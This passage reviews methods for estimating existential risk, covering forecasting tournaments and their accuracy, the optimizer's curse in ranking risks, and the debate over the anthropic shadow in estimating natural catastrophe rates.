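P(existential catastrophe) = P₁ × P₂

where P₁ is the probability of the event and P₂ is the probability that its harm passes the threshold for an existential catastrophe. Suppose the chance of nuclear war in a century is 10%. If P₂ is 1%, the existential risk is 0.1%, and if P₂ is 50%, the risk is 5%. Studying how wars start will not settle which is right, because P₂ depends on how survivors would cope. The location of the threshold is uncertain too.

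Baum also argued that better estimates generally require a larger investment. The ratings in the table mostly fit this, since adapted large models do best on the other three criteria and worst on accessibility. Weighted pooling is an exception because it is hard to do and still scores poorly. Baum also questioned how often decisions need a probability at all. A cheap measure that would help under any plausible estimate can be adopted without waiting for a better estimate.

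In their answer, *Existential Risk Assessment*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) accept that rigour and accessibility trade off against each other, but maintain that the field could easily improve on both. This seems at least partly right, because stating one's reasoning and uncertainty takes very little effort, even if building a good model takes a lot.

They also note that people use "existential catastrophe" both as a description and as a value judgement. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp develop a related objection in *Democratising Risk* (2021). If an existential catastrophe is a loss of humanity's potential, its probability depends on what someone thinks that potential is. Two analysts could agree on every fact about a future in which people live comfortably but never leave the Earth, but disagree about whether it is a catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp want researchers to study extinction and global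 catastrophe separately from the ethics of what humanity should become. That would make estimates easier to compare but leave out some outcomes that Bostrom's definition was meant to cover.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In the largest attempt since then at something like structured elicitation, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people between June and October 2022, some superforecasters and the rest experts on relevant subjects. They made forecasts, explained them and tried to persuade one another. The institute paid bonuses for persuasive explanations and for accurate predictions of what other participants would forecast.

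The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the median forecasts for 2100. In the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

| Group | Catastrophe by 2100 | Human extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 20% | 6% |
| Superforecasters | 9% | 1% |

The gap between the two groups was widest for AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion, neither group had materially changed the other's views.

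There are reasons to be careful with the experts' figures. About 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had been to a meetup of effective altruists, a community in which worry about existential risk is common. Around half the experts dropped out. The wording of a question can also change the estimates. In a separate survey, members of the public put the probability of extinction about six orders of magnitude lower when asked for odds, such as one in a million, than when asked for percentages. Tournament participants were probably less susceptible to this, but nobody knows by how much.

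By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares those answers with the forecasts. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did much better than the public. Individual forecasters still did no better than the simple rules of assuming no change or continuing the current trend. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy substantially, which supports pooling forecasts.

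Both groups underestimated progress in AI. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of that happening by then, while experts had given 8.6%. These results offer little help in choosing between the experts' 6% estimate of extinction risk and the superforecasters' 1%, because short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with forecasts of long-run risk. More questions will resolve in 2030.

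Individual opinion remains as prominent as ever. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". These figures often appear side by side, although Amodei's has no stated deadline and need not mean extinction.

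### Does ranking inflate the top risks?

People use such estimates to rank risks. If every estimate is noisy, the top-ranked risk is likely to be one that somebody has overestimated. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse. The blogger titotal (2026) built a toy model in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* to see how large the effect might be.

The model contains 100 threats. Their true probabilities follow a power law with a minimum of one in ten million, in which threats ten times as probable are ten times as rare. The estimator's error typically spans a factor of 100 in either direction. Across several thousand runs, the top-ranked threat typically had an estimated chance of about 1% of destroying humanity, but its true probability was about one in a million. The median overestimate was a factor of about 60,000.

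The size of the effect depends heavily on the assumptions. With ten threats instead of a hundred, the factor falls to about 1,000. Each additional order of magnitude of typical error multiplies the factor by roughly 100. titotal based the errors on how much forecasters disagree. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal reports that AI experts' estimates of extinction within five years ran from one in 100 billion to one in ten. But forecasters' actual errors could be smaller or larger than the spread of their estimates.

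One reader, dan.pandori, argued that the true risks in the model were too similar and the errors too large, and that these choices produced the result. titotal reran the model with more varied risks and smaller errors, and the median overestimate was still more than a factor of 100. Another reader, Jack_S, objected that the model practically rules out serious threats from the start, and the arithmetic supports this. Under the power law, only one threat in 100,000 has a true probability above 1%, so a list of 100 has about a one in 1,000 chance of containing one, and anyone who starts from that assumption will conclude that almost every alarming estimate is wrong.

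Jack_S also argued that many people came to worry about AI independently and for stated reasons, which should reduce the error. titotal thinks they influenced one another too much for their agreement to count for much. Neither has measured how independent the estimates are. The general point still holds despite these objections, since noisy rankings do tend to exaggerate whatever ranks first. The factor of 60,000 is much less secure, and titotal does not claim it is precise.

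### Is a poor number better than none?

Beard and colleagues think numbers are necessary because funders and governments have to choose between risks, and because reducing one risk sometimes increases another. Rowe and Beard add that setting priorities takes less accuracy than prediction, since it may be enough to know which of two risks is greater. But they warn that an overconfident number can lead to a worse decision than no number. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* takes this position on estimates of extinction from AI.

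The optimizer's curse affects the order of a ranking as well as the numbers in it. If all the estimates are about equally noisy, the risk with the highest estimate is still the best choice on average, as a reader called MaxReith pointed out to titotal. Its estimate is just inflated. This changes when some estimates are much noisier than others. In a second version of the model, half the threats had errors of about one order of magnitude and half had errors of about two. The top threat in the noisier half typically looked 175 times as dangerous as the top threat in the other half, but the threat in the less noisy half was actually about four times as dangerous.

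Actual lists of existential risks mix estimates in this way. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the existential risk from AI over the next century at one in ten and the risk from nuclear war at one in 1,000. Whether a funder should act on that hundredfold difference depends on how much noisier the AI estimate is, and nobody has a good way to measure that. titotal suggests having researchers rank dangers whose probabilities are already known, to see how much the estimates at the top of the list are inflated.

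## Does our survival hide past danger? The anthropic shadow and its critics

Someone who estimates a natural risk from past events can count only those that allowed observers to exist afterward. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because evidence can be gathered only where an observer exists. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that this bias makes people underestimate natural risks. The anthropic shadow is their name for the range of past catastrophes that nobody could discover because those catastrophes would have prevented any observer from existing.

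### The case for a shadow

Their simplest model has one possible catastrophe, such as a supervolcanic eruption, in some past period. P is the chance that it happens, and Q is the chance that humanity survives if it does. The evidence, E, is that people exist today. The likelihood of E is 1 if there was no catastrophe and Q if there was one. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability that the catastrophe happened, given that people exist:

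P(catastrophe | E) = PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

Ćirković and colleagues divide P by this posterior to get what they call the overconfidence parameter:

overconfidence = (1 − P + PQ) / Q

Suppose P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1, and imagine 1,000 planets like the Earth. The eruption happens on 500 of them and kills everyone on 450. Observers remain on 550 planets, and only 50 of those, or one in eleven, had an eruption. The true chance, one in two, is 5.5 times as high as that.

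The factor grows as the catastrophe gets deadlier. With P still at 0.5, it is 50.5 when Q is 0.01 and about 500 when Q is 0.001. As Q nears 0, the top of the fraction approaches 1 − P while the bottom approaches zero, so the factor grows without limit. If nobody could survive the event, every observer would find no such event in their past, however high P is. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events certain to kill everyone.

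### Craters and colliders

Whether a catastrophe falls in the anthropic shadow depends on its timing as well as its severity. The more recent it is, the less severe it has to be. An impact that would have ended the human line a million years ago might have done no harm to our prospects, or even helped them, if it had happened much earlier. Ćirković had already argued in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) that only a small range of impacts at the end of the age of dinosaurs could have led to modern humans.

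Ćirković and colleagues illustrate this by plotting the size of known impact craters against their age. Very large young craters are missing, with one clear exception, the Chicxulub crater from about 65 million years ago. They present the plot only as a possible illustration, since the ages of many craters are poorly known. Very large impacts are also so rare that a recent gap could easily be due to chance.

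They expect the bias to affect hazards that could have destroyed our species or its ancestors, that remain quite uncertain, and whose frequency is estimated mostly from records on Earth. Their list includes asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanic eruptions, nearby supernovae and gamma-ray bursts, and extremely strong solar flares. The effect should be weaker for supernovae, because astronomers can observe them in other galaxies. The Moon preserves craters better than the Earth does, but researchers cannot yet date enough of them precisely, and most of the large ones come from an unusual period about four billion years ago.

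The argument also applies to the safety of particle colliders. Some physicists have asked whether a collider could trigger vacuum decay, in which empty space falls into a lower energy state and a destructive bubble spreads at the speed of light. Piet Hut and Martin Rees replied in 1983 that cosmic rays have produced far more energetic collisions throughout the history of the Earth and the Moon, and both have survived. Ćirković and colleagues object that vacuum decay has Q = 0. Nobody could observe that it had happened, so in their view the Earth's survival is no reassurance. They accept Hut and Rees's other point, that colliders cause far fewer risky collisions than nature does. But this comparison is reassuring only if the natural rate of disasters is known to be low.

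### Two attempts at a correction

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, had already looked for a bound on the rate of such disasters that did not rely on the Earth's survival. This is simple for some scenarios. For example, none of the other planets in the solar system has collapsed into a black hole, and we would still be here to notice if one had. Vacuum decay is harder because it would reach us as soon as we could see it.

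Tegmark and Bostrom therefore used the date of the Earth's formation. If vacuum decay destroys a region after τ years on average, the region's chance of surviving for a time t is e^(−t/τ). When τ is short, nearly all observers live on planets that formed early, because few regions last long enough to produce late ones. Tegmark and Bostrom took an estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each date, multiplied it by e^(−t/τ), and calculated the share of observers whose planet would have formed as late as ours. The Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If τ were below 2.5 billion years, fewer than 5% of observers would live on a planet that formed so late. This gives a lower bound on τ of 2.5 billion years at 95% confidence, or 1.1 billion years at 99.9% confidence.

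A Brookhaven National Laboratory report had estimated that nature produces the dangerous kinds of collisions at least 1,000 times as often as colliders do. Tegmark and Bostrom combined this with a rounded bound of one natural catastrophe per billion years and put the annual risk from colliders below one in a trillion. The bound does not cover nuclear war, engineered diseases or natural disasters that leave a planet habitable.

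Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used the age of our species instead. If the natural extinction rate is μ per year, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). *Homo sapiens* has survived at least 200,000 years. At an annual risk of 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would be about one in a million, so they consider the true risk almost certainly lower. They think it is probably below 1 in 87,000, or below 1 in 870,000 if they include the record of the whole genus *Homo*.

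They then tested whether selection could have distorted these bounds. Early humans may have needed a long time to become able to study their own past, in which case anyone able to do so would find a long history behind them. They modelled this transition as a single chance step, a step that becomes more likely over time, a series of steps, or a fixed delay. With a single chance step, the bounds moved by less than a factor of two, however long the step was expected to take. They moved so little because, if the extinction rate were high, only lineages that developed unusually quickly would produce observers, and those observers would see a short history.

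A fixed delay removes that protection. If science always took 195,000 years to appear, every observer would find at least 195,000 years of survival, so this method could not use those years to estimate the risk of extinction. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think such a fixed delay is implausible. They point to art and advanced tools in Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before comparable behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. Their bounds are also consistent with the extinction rates of other mammals. The bounds apply only to natural risks that have stayed constant or fallen, so they do not cover nuclear weapons.

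### A volcano seen from Mars

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) argues that no correction was needed. Thomas imagines a series of generations on Earth, with a chance P of a supervolcanic eruption before each one. Life has a chance Q of surviving each eruption. Jack, who belongs to the nth generation, knows Q and wants to estimate P. He finds k eruptions in the geological record, none of which ended life.

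The chance of k eruptions in n periods, none fatal, is

C(n,k) × P^k × (1 − P)^(n−k) × Q^k

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to arrange k eruptions among n periods. Jack needs to compare this likelihood for different values of P. The factor Q^k is the same for all of them, so it cannot favour one over another. The best-fitting value of P is k/n, exactly as if he were estimating how often a coin lands heads. With a long enough record, he should become confident that P is close to k/n.

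Ćirković and colleagues give the same formula when they extend their model to several disasters. They write α for the chance of a disaster and β for the chance that it is lethal, so α is P and 1 − β is Q. Their survival factor is (1 − β)^k, which does not contain α. If all values of α and β are equally probable beforehand, as they assume, the most probable value of α is k/n, whatever β is. Their general model therefore supports Thomas's conclusion, though they do not draw it.

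Thomas attributes the result to two effects that cancel out. Long survival is evidence that eruptions are rare, but given survival, the observed frequency tends to understate the true rate. For example, we can compare two possible values of P for a record of 11 periods with one eruption, again with Q at 0.1.

| Probability | If P = 1/11 | If P = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Life survives all 11 periods | 39% | 0.14% |
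| Exactly one eruption, given survival | 9.9% | 39% |
| Both | 3.9% | 0.054% |

Given survival, a single eruption is about four times as likely if P is 1/2 as if it is 1/11. But survival itself is about 280 times as likely if P is 1/11. Together, these favour 1/11 by about 72 to 1, and the ratio would be the same if eruptions never killed anyone.

To test whether Jack's dependence on survival matters, Thomas imagines Jill, who lives on Mars. The Martians face no extinction risk, and Jill would exist even if life on Earth had ended, so no part of the Earth's history is in anthropic shadow for her. She studies the same record as Jack and estimates P as k/n. If they share all their evidence about the Earth, the only remaining difference is that Jack knows he is Jack and Jill knows she is Jill. Thomas sees no reason why that should change either one's estimate of volcanic activity.

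Toby Crisford had reached much the same conclusion in 2022 in *Against Anthropic Shadow*, where he imagined a catastrophe that sometimes turns the sky permanently green instead of killing people. People under a blue sky can expect to find fewer catastrophes in their past than the true rate would suggest. But the blue sky is also evidence of a low rate, and once they have counted the past catastrophes, its colour gives them no further information about the rate.

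### What the figure 5.5 measures

The factor of 5.5 is correct when P is already known. If P is 1/2 and Q is 0.1, survivors will find eruptions in about one period in eleven, and the true chance is 5.5 times that frequency. Jack, however, knows the frequency and wants to find the chance. Multiplying his one in eleven by 5.5 would ignore the evidence about P that his survival already gave him. Thomas compares this to base-rate neglect, the mistake of interpreting a medical test without considering how common the disease is.

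The same reasoning applies to an event that nobody could survive. Jack will find no eruptions, so his best estimate of P is zero. That is probably too low, just as zero is probably too low an estimate of the chance of heads for a coin that has landed tails 1,000 times in a row. The remedy in both cases is a sensible prior and a long record.

On this reasoning, the two corrections discarded good evidence. Tegmark and Bostrom assumed that observers had evolved, although frequent vacuum decay would have made that unlikely. Thomas applies the simple survival formula to the 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang and gets a 95% bound of about 4.5 billion years for τ, compared with Tegmark and Bostrom's 2.5 billion. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' original bounds hold even with a fixed delay, because surviving the delay is itself evidence of a low extinction rate. Hut and Rees's appeal to the Earth's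 survival also becomes a reasonable argument again.

### Being one observer among many

The cancellation works only if survival counts as evidence, as in the first row of the table. Anyone defending the anthropic shadow has to explain why it should not count. They could argue that nobody can observe their own non-existence, so existing should never surprise anyone. Crisford tests this argument with two guns, one that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000. A player picks one at random, pulls the trigger and survives. If the player learned nothing from surviving, they would have no reason to prefer the same gun for a second round, yet switching would almost certainly be fatal.

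A more serious reason involves self-locating evidence, which is information about who, where or when one is, such as "I am Jack". Philosophers disagree about how to use it. Under the self-indication assumption, a person's own existence favours hypotheses on which more observers exist. The critics' reply to the doomsday argument relies on this assumption. The assumption also removes the anthropic shadow, because safer worlds contain more surviving observers. Under the rival self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were picked at random from the observers who actually exist in some reference class, the group they could have turned out to belong to.

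Self-sampling can restore the shadow, but only under special conditions. It does so if there are so many inhabited planets that some are bound to reach our stage of history, whether eruptions are common or rare, and if the reference class contains only observers at that stage. Such observers are then certain to exist on either hypothesis, so their existence favours neither, and only the second row of the table is left. Crisford finds this reference class arbitrary and hard to define outside a toy model. He adds that Bostrom himself rejected the doomsday argument because its conclusion depends so heavily on the choice of reference class.

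Commenters on Eli Rose's forum post about Thomas's paper (2024) calculated how much of the shadow remains with a wider reference class. In their example, the risk of extinction per period is either 1/2 or 1/10, with equal prior probability. A full shadow would leave the probability of the higher risk at 50% after one period of survival. With a single planet and two periods, both assumptions lower it to 35.7%. Lukas Finnveden showed that with two planets, self-sampling lowers it only to 38.5%. Another commenter, trammell, attributed the difference to the doomsday argument rather than to hidden catastrophes, and Finnveden largely agreed.

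Thomas does not rely on the self-indication assumption. He thinks people should match their beliefs to known chances in ordinary situations, whatever they would believe if they didn't know who they were. Otherwise, someone flipping a coin would first have to work out how the result might affect the number of people in the universe. He expects this step to be controversial, and it is probably the best one to challenge in his argument.

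Another commenter, Scott Alexander, pointed out that most planets cannot support life. We should not conclude from the Earth that planets are usually habitable, so selection does seem to distort some inferences. The reply was that our history is still a good guide to our own planet, even if it is a poor guide to others. The Earth's rate is what matters for human survival.

Nobody seems to have published a detailed defence of the 2010 calculation against Thomas's criticism since, though the wider debate continues. Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, argues that these problems are ordinary uncertainty about selection and not special to observers, which fits Thomas's view. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) grew out of a paper by the statistician Radford Neal but ends up disagreeing with it.

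### Lucky planets and overdue catastrophes

Before Thomas's paper came out, Turchin (2022) defended a weaker version of the anthropic shadow in *A Pin and a Balloon*. Turchin accepts that the self-indication assumption is a strong argument against extreme cases, such as vacuum decay every 10,000 years. But dangerous planets that survived by luck could still outnumber safe ones. Suppose there are 10,000 dangerous planets, of which 1% survive, and ten perfectly safe planets. Observers will then live on 100 dangerous planets and ten safe ones, so most of them will be on planets that survived by luck.

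This is a good reason to start with a high estimate of the danger, but it does not show that survival is uninformative. The odds that a given planet is dangerous were 1,000 to 1 at the start and are 10 to 1 among the survivors, which is the hundredfold drop that Bayes' theorem requires. Turchin also suggests that danger and habitability may be correlated, since impacts may have brought the Earth its water and cleared the way for mammals. That too affects the prior, but how much it matters depends on facts about other planets that nobody has.

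Turchin replied to Snyder-Beattie and colleagues that only people who can understand the anthropic shadow should count as observers, and such people have been common for only about fifty years. However, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues argued that observers *could* have appeared much earlier, not that they did.

Turchin is more worried about what he calls anthropic fragility. An overinflated balloon may last a while if untouched, but a pin will burst it at once. Similarly, a natural catastrophe might be long overdue, with the Earth spared only by luck, so a small human action could set it off. His main example is runaway global warming, where greenhouse gases push the climate past an unknown threshold and warming then sustains itself until the planet is uninhabitable. He estimates that even a strong shadow would probably leave humanity millions of years before a natural disaster, but it could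 mean that the warming threshold is much closer than the past suggests.

Thomas's volcano model does not settle this, because it assumes a constant chance of eruption and no human interference. A hazard that builds up over time needs a different model. But the case for caution does not depend on an anthropic shadow. If people are changing the atmosphere in an unprecedented way, its past stability is a limited guide to what will happen, even if the record is unbiased.

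### Evidence from beyond the Earth

Both sides can agree on evidence that does not depend on the Earth's history. Astronomers can count the asteroids whose orbits come near ours, and the count would be the same whether or not an earlier impact had nearly wiped out our ancestors. Ćirković and colleagues acknowledge that such surveys now matter more than craters for estimating the risk of impacts. They also say that knowledge of our part of the galaxy gives a fairly unbiased estimate of the chance of a collision with a black hole or passing star.

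Ćirković and colleagues mention a faint possibility that surveys have missed large, dark comets, which only their old craters would reveal. Supervolcanoes are harder to study independently of the Earth's own record, because the ash and collapsed craters that show how often they erupt are all part of it. The closest equivalent to an asteroid survey would be a map of the underground hot spots that could produce such an eruption.
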